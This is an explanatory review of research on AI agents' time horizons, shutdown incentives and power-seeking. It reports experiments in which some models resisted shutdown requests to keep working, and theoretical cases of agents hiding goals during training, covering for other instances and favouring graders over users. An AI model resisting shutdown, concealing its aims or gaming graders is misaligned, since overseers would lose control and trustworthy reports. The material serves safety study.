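The typical miss is the average factor by which a run was longer or shorter than requested. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to run. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed the requested time much more closely on open-ended tasks, where it could always keep improving the result. Switching between Claude Code and Codex, the programs that give the models their tools, changed the results far less than switching models did.

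Agents sometimes finished on time by waiting after their work was apparently done. Among 49 on-time Astra runs on agentic tasks, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24, and sleeping after apparently finishing in 14. In a larger set of 158 runs that included exam questions, it slept in 9%. Fable was still making progress near the end in all four of its on-time agentic runs, but on one exam question it had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

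These agents were told both to complete the task and to spend a certain time on it, and the two instructions could conflict. Stopping early often made no difference to the score. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour. A user who sets a time because extra effort is valuable would want the agent to keep looking for improvements. An agent that sleeps follows the request literally but doesn't serve that purpose, and one that stops early without saying so leaves the user not knowing whether more time would have helped.

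Keeping to a requested time was a different skill from predicting how long a task would take. Before starting, each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes. When no time was requested, the median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Astra kept to requested times best, but its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9.

Agents were better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, but only when its record contained clues such as timestamps. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7% with these clues and by a factor of 5.4 without them. Agents therefore seem to infer elapsed time from such clues rather than sense it, which fits Sehgal and colleagues' finding that a countdown helps.

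Each agent attempted each task only once per requested period, and all runs used the same wording and the highest reasoning setting. Different wording might change how often agents treat the period as a requirement or as a rough guide. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that better timekeeping can be misused. They cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to work out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

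### Estimating the remaining budget

An agent's budget may also be a number of tokens, a sum of money or some other resource. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget limit, then replayed each run up to every intermediate turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or report that the task was impossible within the budget. The tests used five models on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse, where the budget covered money, time and storage space.

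In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that they could finish the task more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually changed their answer only in the last fifth of the run. How well a model did the task was only weakly related to how good its estimates were. In the search tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but the ranges it gave contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

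These errors are the opposite of those in AgentTime, where agents expected to take longer than they did. The two studies mostly used different models, and agents estimated minutes in AgentTime but tokens and other resources in the other study. An agent could underestimate the number of steps it needs and still overestimate the minutes if it assumes each step takes as long as it would take a person. Neither study tested this explanation.

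Even imperfect estimates could save resources. Stopping an agent as soon as it declared a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. Training improved the simpler judgement of whether a task was feasible, raising a small model's accuracy on the box-pushing puzzles from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, the ranges it gave as resource estimates contained the amount actually needed only 47% of the time.

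A language model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For an agent on a long task, a nearly full window can act as a deadline. Suppose an agent believes it has room for two more steps when it has room for 50. If it wraps up early, it is following a plan that would be right if only two steps remained. This would look like impatience, but correcting the agent's belief would be enough to change its behaviour. An experimenter could test this by varying only how much room the agent thinks it has, while keeping the task and the real window the same. Lin and colleagues' method cannot test it, because the model makes its estimates on a replayed run, where they cannot affect when the run stopped.

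### What METR's "time horizon" measures

The evaluator METR publishes a widely used measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length means the time skilled people need, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note is a proxy for difficulty. A model with a ten-hour time horizon can often do work that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

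The length of task an agent can complete is different from how far into the future it counts consequences when it chooses. A chess program that searches only a few moves ahead can win an 80-move game, and an agent might finish a ten-hour programming task by repeatedly choosing the step that most improves the code right away. An agent that gives weight to distant consequences may also be unable to complete long tasks. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the payment ten years away 96% of the time, but this does not mean that it could complete even an hour of skilled work. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" in a third sense, to mean the date when someone assesses the outcome, which is closer to a fixed deadline.

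Growth in METR's measure is evidence that agents can carry out longer projects, but not that they care about a more distant future. The two may be connected, since someone who wants an agent to manage a long project may train it to give weight to late results. Showing this would take a separate test in which the agent must give up something early in a task for a much later benefit.

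## How an agent's horizon affects shutdown and power-seeking

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival, because it collects no rewards once it is off. Suppose an agent will receive a reward of 1 at every step, starting one step from now. There is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off before the first reward, but it can prevent this by taking an immediate penalty of 3. With n steps left, its total is n − 3 if it takes the penalty and n/2 on average if it accepts the risk, so it takes the penalty if more than 6 steps remain. In an endless task with exponential discounting and discount factor γ, the rewards are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The agent takes the penalty if half of this is more than 3, which is true when γ is above 6/7, or about 0.857.

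The same calculation applies to acquiring resources. If the agent can spend 3 units to raise its income by half a unit per step, it does so under the same conditions. Upgrading the workshop was a choice of this kind.

An agent's incentive to resist shutdown fades as a fixed deadline approaches. An agent that can collect 20 rewards before the deadline gains by resisting at the start, but not once it has collected 14 of them. An agent with a moving horizon of ten steps always has the same reason to resist, and one with a moving horizon of five steps never has a reason. The fading incentive helps operators only if the agent had no chance to resist earlier. If the 50% risk recurs before every reward and the agent can remove it for good by giving up 3 units of reward once, it does so with as few as four steps left, and in an endless task it does so if the discount factor γ is above about 0.785.

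With a moving horizon, an agent's incentive to resist shutdown may also not show until the shutdown is near. Suppose an agent counts only its next ten rewards, and the 50% risk of shutdown comes after the eighth. Only two of the rewards it counts are at stake, so it plans to accept the risk. When the shutdown is three rewards away, seven are at stake, and the agent gives up some reward to prevent it. A test done long before the shutdown would miss this change. An agent with a fixed deadline would make the same choice at both times, as long as resisting meant giving up the same amount of reward.

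### Options and power

These sums assume that staying on is worth something to the agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how often that would be true across many possible reward functions. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out their results and challenges their conclusions.

They define the power of a state s as

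Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the value of the best policy from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a building through its hall. Once inside, it can stay where it is or move freely between the hall and two other rooms. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 per step are assigned to the four states (shutdown, hall and two rooms) in one of 24 equally likely orders. The shutdown state has a power of 1.5, the average reward. The hall has a power of 2.75, because from there the agent can go to the best of three states. These figures are the same for every γ, but how often shutdown is the best choice depends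 on γ.

| Discount factor | Orders in which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 12 of 24 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 10 of 24 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 8 of 24 |
| Above 2/3 | 6 of 24 |

A very short-sighted agent compares shutdown only with the hall, the first state it would otherwise enter, so it shuts down in half of the possible reward orders. A far-sighted agent shuts down only if shutdown has the highest reward of all four states. If the building had 99 states instead of three, the far-sighted agent would shut down in 1% of orders.

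Turner and colleagues prove two general versions of this. First, if a state offers at least the same possible futures as another, after relabelling, it has at least as much power under most reward functions. Second, if two actions lead to separate regions, the one that keeps more futures open is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" means that, of all the ways to reassign the rewards to states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. Both theorems hold for every γ below 1, so they do not require a patient agent, though patience strengthens the effect in the example. Turner and colleagues also conclude, from a related result without discounting, that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture that, with γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

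Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections, one of which is that the theorems concern keeping options open, which is much weaker than taking power from humanity. An agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

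He also objects that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With 100 such states in the example, a far-sighted agent would choose Dreamland in 100 of every 103 cases. Either designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as one, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

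The most damaging objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has. Most rearrangements of those rewards favour avoiding shutdown, but this matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad compares this with a person who would help an old lady across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make the person likely to have grown up wanting to rob her.

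In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to connect the theorems to training. They consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or go to states that never appeared in training. Shutdown gives its reward once, but the agent can revisit some of the other states and collect their rewards again. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any of these revisitable states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for a revisitable state gives a function that fits the training data equally well, but a sufficiently patient agent would avoid shutdown under it. The more revisitable states there are, the more such swaps are possible.

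This makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce every reward function that fits the data. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this condition is implausible for current systems, which learn general features of situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. He concedes that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but the theorem does not address training data.

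### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* starts from an agent's preferences instead of counting reward functions. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why ordinary-looking preferences make this difficult.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed, and tries to cause one if it prefers what will happen after a press. The proof needs six conditions, most of them standard requirements for consistent choice. The most contested condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

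The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. There are then 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and complete (meaning that any two options are either ranked or exactly equal), it can be neutral about at most 6 of these pairs. If it were neutral about more, two short lives with different numbers of facts, such as four and five, would both be exactly equal to the same long life, although the agent prefers the short life with more facts.

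Thornley's third theorem involves the agent's horizon. Here ⟨6, 2⟩ means a life in which the agent achieves 6 units at the first step and 2 at the second, and ⟨6, shutdown⟩ means one in which it achieves 6 units and is then shut down. If the agent is exactly neutral between these two, and patient enough to give up 1 unit now for 2 units at the next step, it prefers ⟨5, 4⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩ and therefore to ⟨6, shutdown⟩. This means it would give up a unit at the first step to avoid shutdown. It also prefers ⟨6, 2⟩ to ⟨7, 0⟩, and therefore ⟨6, shutdown⟩ to ⟨7, 0⟩, so it would give up a unit to cause shutdown. If the agent is not neutral between the first two lives, at least one of these conclusions still follows.

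The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with the shutdown button, so operators cannot rely on that loss to deter it. Making the agent less patient would help, but would also make it less useful. An agent with no patience would maximise the result of each action, and Thornley expects that it would seem to people to be "flailing wildly".

Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems leave out the effect of asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice in two ways. First, an agent that cares about people's wishes would rather comply with a request to stop than block the button, even if everything that followed were the same. This violates the condition that the agent doesn't care about interference. Second, the request is evidence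 that continuing may do harm. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 by continuing, but a request convinces it that there is a 15% chance of causing a loss of 100. Continuing now has an expected value of −5, so the agent prefers to stop.

The second effect depends on the horizon. If the loss would come 20 steps from now and the agent considers only the next five, the warning doesn't change its calculation. The warning also matters only if the agent counts harm to people as a loss. Thorstad argues that failing to do everything people want is very different from caring so little about them as to risk a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair objection to his target, the use of the theorems as evidence of existential risk. It is less reassuring about ordinary cases, where the harm is smaller and an agent that values its task slightly too highly might still prefer to finish it.

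### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences by training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to the step at which it shuts down. The agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step trajectory, however good or bad either is. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing at random.

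A competent agent treats no length of life as impossible, whatever it does, so its real choices are between gambles that include all the same lengths. Having no preference between lengths therefore does not mean that the agent would choose at random when asked to shut down. Thornley adds a second condition, called neutrality, under which an agent with no preference between lengths of life will not give up anything to make one length more likely than another. In Thornley's illustration, an ice cream shop uses a wheel to pick the flavour, and a customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the owner to bias the wheel.

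In his main example, an agent wants only to make paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it shuts down after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it shuts down after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of lasting two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately at each of the two lengths, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both, and allows it. If the agent in this section's first example were neutral, it would also stop giving up 3, however many steps it had left.

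A neutral agent can still plan ahead, because it acts as if its chances of lasting to each date were fixed. Suppose the workshop manager assumes an equal chance of lasting two or four steps. Upgrading at once earns 5 over two steps or 15 over four, an average of 10. Selling throughout earns 6 or 12, an average of 9, so the manager upgrades. Under the proposal, an agent can therefore be patient without resisting shutdown, whereas the third theorem links the two for agents with complete preferences.

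Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off. It might swap a good ten-step life for a twenty-step one, then swap that for a worse ten-step life. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, in which the agent refuses the second swap because of what it has already given up. His proposal only requires that an agent can choose this way, whether or not doing so is rational.

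Researchers train such agents by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and preventing the agents from remembering their earlier choices, so that they learn to vary them at random. Thornley had proposed this method in earlier work. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested it on simple reinforcement learning agents and found that it worked well. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks. In small grids, the agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible lengths, and what share of the available coins it collected given the length. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

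Thorstad points out, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, that these scores do not show the agents were useful in the ordinary sense. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that plays each half the time and collects every coin gets a perfect score. It averages 50.5 coins, but would earn 100 by always extending the game. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you are better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. The flaw in that argument is that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to this kind of objection that the agent makes no mistake by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer to run for longer. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but its users may still want it to keep working.

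If running out of battery counts as the end of a trajectory, a neutral can-collecting robot has no reason to stop and recharge, because for any given length of service it collects at least as many cans by continuing to search. Designers might avoid this by counting only deliberate shutdown as an end, but the robot would have to learn that distinction.

The safety guarantee also rules out resistance only if, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has some way of allowing it that is at least as good for every possible shutdown date and better for at least one. If seizing a factory would let an agent make more paperclips by every possible shutdown date, neutrality would not stop it, even if controlling the factory also made the agent harder to switch off. The proposal removes the incentive to sacrifice performance to delay shutdown, but it leaves the incentive to gain power that is useful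 whenever shutdown happens.

### Making AI care only about the near future

A simpler idea is to shorten the horizon. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes a question-answering AI that gives no value to anything after a fixed date. Deceiving people now to gain control after that date would be worthless to it. The proposal needs a clock that the agent cannot alter, which the paper suggests basing on a process such as radioactive decay.

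The more easily an agent can resist shutdown, the shorter its horizon must be to remove the incentive. In this section's first example, resisting has a cost of 3, and any horizon of up to six steps is short enough. If the agent becomes more capable and the cost falls to 0.4, it gains by resisting even with one step left. A program might also make six decisions in a fraction of a second, while a company might take six months, so a one-hour horizon would leave a fast agent plenty of time to plan. An agent can also do lasting damage without resisting anyone. For example, an agent told to maximise a bank balance by midnight might sell equipment that the business needs in the morning.

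In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when a budget runs out. Any loss beyond the budget falls on the person the agent works for. In their example, an assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the conversation ends when it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one.

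| Action | Possible effects on satisfaction | True average | Average as the agent counts it, with 10 left and one round to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent can lose no more than the 10 it has left, so it treats losses of 20 and 100 the same and gives the extreme answer. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome would not help, because the agent would never experience the extra loss. The designers would have to make a safer action more rewarding instead.

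With many rounds to go and a low budget, the same agent repeatedly asks for detail because it has a long future to protect. A long horizon therefore makes the agent cautious but also gives it a reason to keep running, while a short one removes both. This result comes from a model with a single known budget and perfectly rational agents, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often real agents act on it. It is still a serious problem for the proposal, because an agent that is indifferent to stopping is also indifferent to the consequences it leaves behind.

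A short horizon can even make shutdown the best choice. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down would still do so if its environment changed slightly. Suppose that every policy within some margin of the best one reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, so the guarantee depends on ruling out this behaviour.

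Short-sighted agents are also less useful. The workshop manager who looks two steps ahead never upgrades, and many valuable projects bring losses before gains. People could reward each action according to how useful they expect it to be in the long term, as in a training method called MONA, but the agent is then only as far-sighted as they are.

An agent that cares only about the present might still act for the benefit of other versions of itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its successor's reward by 10. A short-sighted agent should press it. But if the agent thinks that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, it may conclude that either both press or neither does. It would then expect a total of −9 if it presses (1 from its own press, minus 10 from its predecessor's) and 0 if it doesn't, so it refrains. An agent that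 considers only what its action causes would still press, because it can't change what its predecessor chose.

Uncertainty can have the same effect without any such reasoning. Suppose the loss of 10 units falls on every version of the agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. It refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those later versions. In another case, an agent can take 1 unit for itself or give up 1 so that its predecessor gains 10. It may give up the unit if it suspects that the predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist.

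Refraining from pressing a button is harmless, but an agent could reason in the same way about hiding its aims during training so that a later version can pursue them, even if this left it worse off. These are thought experiments, and nobody has shown that current agents reason like this. They show that limiting how far ahead an agent counts its own rewards is not enough to make it ignore the future. Whether it ignores the future also depends on how it reasons about copies of itself and on what it wants, since an agent could have the immediate goal of never pressing the button.

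### Shutdown requests in tests of current models

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. As Thorstad reports, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 prevented the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%.

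The models may just have been following their original instruction to finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that three models stopped resisting shutdown entirely when told that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when told that shutdown would erase them so that a more capable system could replace them. A model that valued its own future should have resisted more in that case.

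In a much larger study, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases in each setting, while the small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of cases on Terminal-Bench 2.

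Much of the remaining non-compliance seems to come from doubt that the request is genuine. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, and Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23% when Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking whether it was genuine. But in the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. For some models, the stated reason was to finish the task first.

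Biyani and colleagues also varied how far into the work the request came, which is the closest either experiment comes to testing the effect of horizon. If an agent receives reward at every step until a fixed end, its resistance should fade as the end approaches. If it receives a single reward for finishing, its resistance may instead increase. Suppose the reward for finishing is 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent can again give up 3 units of reward to remove a 50% chance of shutdown. It does so only if it is at most four steps from finishing.

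| Setting | Non-compliance early in the record | Non-compliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, all models | below its mid-record peak of 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen only | 21.6% | 2.9% |
| Developer sessions | between 1.2% and 1.5% | between 1.2% and 1.5% |

The rise on SWE-bench fits a single reward for finishing, and responses that described the task as nearly complete became more common towards the end. The fall in Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench came mostly from fewer complaints that the request was suspicious, although it resembles the effect of a fading incentive. Some models also took a warning about the token budget as a reason to hurry, even though it told them to stop at once. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

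These tests do not show how far ahead the models consider consequences. The position of a request in the record does not measure how much work is left, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its response. The tests also cover only compliance with a request that has already arrived, so an agent that discouraged its operators from ever making one would get a perfect score. In addition, they cover only goals supplied by the prompt. A direct test of the horizon would keep the request and the task the same, vary how many rewarded steps the agent believes remain, and penalize the agent for continuing.

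## Whether short training episodes produce short-sighted goals

Developers might train an agent only on short tasks to give it a short horizon, but training controls the horizon only indirectly. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its return, which counts rewards only up to the end of the episode. The period that the return covers is the action's training span. The trained agent's horizon can be shorter or longer than this span.

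Suppose the can-collecting robot trains in one-day episodes, and its designers reset the office and the robot every night. One possible robot wants to collect as many cans as it can by six o'clock, while another wants to collect as many as it can over all time. If both know about the resets, they behave identically in training, because nothing they do today affects tomorrow. They earn equal rewards, so training cannot favour either one. Now suppose the resets stop, and in the last hour of the day each robot can either collect three more cans or oil its gripper, which brings in one extra can on every later day. The first robot collects the cans and the second oils its gripper, although no training episode rewarded it for looking past six o'clock.

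Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode need not be a single conversation or run of a program. If a model receives one reward for writing a program and a separate one for reporting its own mistakes, the two tasks are separate episodes. If many model instances share a single reward for a large project, their work can form one episode.

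Training over a very short horizon can still produce behaviour that is coherent over a long one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models, which learn by predicting one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

### Why training leaves later goals open

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out the general argument. Training penalises a model for neglecting consequences that affect its reward on the episode. It puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the episode, because later events don't affect that reward. If a model gives up reward during the episode to gain something afterwards, training weakens whatever led it to do so.

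Short training episodes may still produce long-term goals, because training penalises such a goal only when the model acts on it in a way that lowers reward during the episode. Carlsmith describes two main ways a long-term goal could arise and survive. In the first, the model acquires the goal before it understands that it is in training. Goals have no time limit by default, and "collect cans" may be easier to learn than "collect cans before six". In the second, the model already understands its situation. A model with almost any long-term goal then has a reason to score well, because a poor score could lead training to change the goal. Training might therefore strengthen a long-term goal because the goal makes the model try harder for reward.

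Developers could look for such goals by offering a model chances to give up reward on the episode for something later, and then train it not to accept. This should work best early in training, before the model can recognise the test and decline the trade to protect its goal. Training may also favour goals that stay within the episode, because a model that seeks reward for some later purpose has to do extra reasoning about that purpose. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might fade if the model never needs it during training.

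Experiments on other kinds of goals support the premise that training leaves goals underdetermined. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents in more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features of the environments drive how goals generalise. In the robot example, the nightly reset never varies, so the rewards give the robot no reason to include six o'clock in its goal. However, neither the coin experiment nor Brown and Young's measured how far ahead the agents' goals reached.

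### Reward on this episode or on later ones

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong distinguishes two kinds of models that seek reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward-seeker tries to get as much reward as possible on the current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also seeks reward on other episodes, such as those of every model instance that shares its weights. The second kind is more dangerous because its instances have a reason to cooperate with each other and to hide behaviour that would keep developers from deploying the model.

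Which kind emerges may depend on what the model takes itself to be. The text that models learn from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its instances were one individual, and developers often train them all to have a consistent character. A model that starts to pursue reward might therefore count the reward of every instance as its own. The analysis cites one transcript as weak evidence. In it, a model that was supposed to write instructions for a cheating-detection classifier reasoned about how to weaken them, although the classifier would not check that episode. However, researchers had built this model specifically to cheat.

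A model could care about many episodes and still ignore everything after the next hour, because thousands of instances may run at once. Such a model would not try to protect its goals from training, because training would change them too late to matter to it.

Training can distinguish the two kinds of reward-seeker if one episode affects another. In a method called confessions, a model earns a separate reward for reporting honestly how it did an earlier task. An honest confession might earn a reward of 1 and concealment 0, but confessing would lead developers to close a loophole worth 1 in each of the next five episodes.

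| Model | Isolated episode | Confession | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants reward on this episode | earns full reward | confesses and earns 1 | reinforces the behaviour |
| Wants reward on later episodes too | earns full reward | conceals and earns 0 | weakens the behaviour |
| The same, but protects its goal from training | earns full reward | confesses and earns 1 | reinforces the behaviour |

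Similar conflicts arise when several instances work on one codebase and each is rewarded for its own part. An instance that does worse on its own part because it helps the others gets less reward. Isolated episodes have no such penalty, and according to the analysis, most current training uses isolated episodes.

The penalty can change the model's goal or teach the model to hide it. Changing the goal may take only a small adjustment, since on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers differ only in whose reward they count. A beyond-episode reward-seeker is also likely to give itself away before it learns to be careful, because it can easily cover for another instance during training, whereas a model that wants paperclips can do little to get them. On the other hand, a reward-seeker already thinks about how developers judge it, which is most of what it needs to protect its goal. A model that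 hides its goal is also more likely to pass the developers' checks. Because the two goals are similar, an on-episode reward-seeker might also gradually come to seek beyond-episode reward after deployment, for instance through notes that instances leave for each other.

For near-future models, the analysis gives a 55% probability to on-episode reward-seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that protect their goals, and 20% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that don't. These figures are personal judgements. They assume that the model is one of these three types, so they do not give the chance that training produces a reward-seeker at all. The main reasons for favouring the first type are that near-future models will probably not be good at protecting their goals, that their sense of self seems easy to change, and that some training episodes will probably interact.

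### Selection over many episodes

Even if every reward in training is short-term, another process may select models by their results over a longer period. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They used a repeated choice in which one action always raises the present reward but lowers the next one. A learner with γ = 0 should always take that action. But when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, the learners often ended up not taking it.

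If pressing a button gains a learner 1 now and takes 10 from its successor, a learner that always presses averages −9 per step and one that never presses averages 0. Selecting learners by total reward therefore favours the one that never presses. Krueger and colleagues showed in an experiment that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but their learners need not have had far-sighted goals, since a simple habit of not pressing would also have been selected. They proposed moving learners between environments during training, so that a learner does not inherit the results of its own earlier actions.

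Developers also select over long periods when they test several models, discard those that misbehave and deploy the rest. Redwood Research argues that this selection could favour goals other than reward. It uses the term fitness-seekers for models that want whatever gets their behaviour selected, or something closely tied to it, and describes three pure types:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward that all its actions on the episode share.
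- A return-on-the-action seeker wants only the return that reinforces its present action, and is indifferent to its other actions.
- A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model that does the work after training, even if this means giving up reward.

When a model gets a single undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, so the first two types behave identically. The third has a longer horizon and would be harder for developers to detect. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its training process inside an isolated system. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even though it can predict that developers may then decline to deploy it. An influence-seeker would refuse, because it aims to be deployed.

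If developers keep training after failed tests until the failures stop, they may remove models with short-term goals and keep models with longer-term ones. Redwood Research also expects short-term goals to be unstable in models that reflect on their goals. A model that mostly pursues its current reward has little reason to influence its successors' goals, so even a weak long-term goal could gradually take over. These are theoretical arguments about idealised types of model, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed motives.

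### Testing whether models follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether training makes models give more weight to what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their work. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in a prompt that the two differ also doesn't work well, because the model may recognise the test.

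They therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. For each experiment they generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and style guides. One version of these documents stated that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other version stated the reverse. They trained one copy of the model on each version and compared the code the two copies wrote. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no model behaviour to imitate.

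Højmark and colleagues applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader in all three contests. Results for contests between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any stated preference. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

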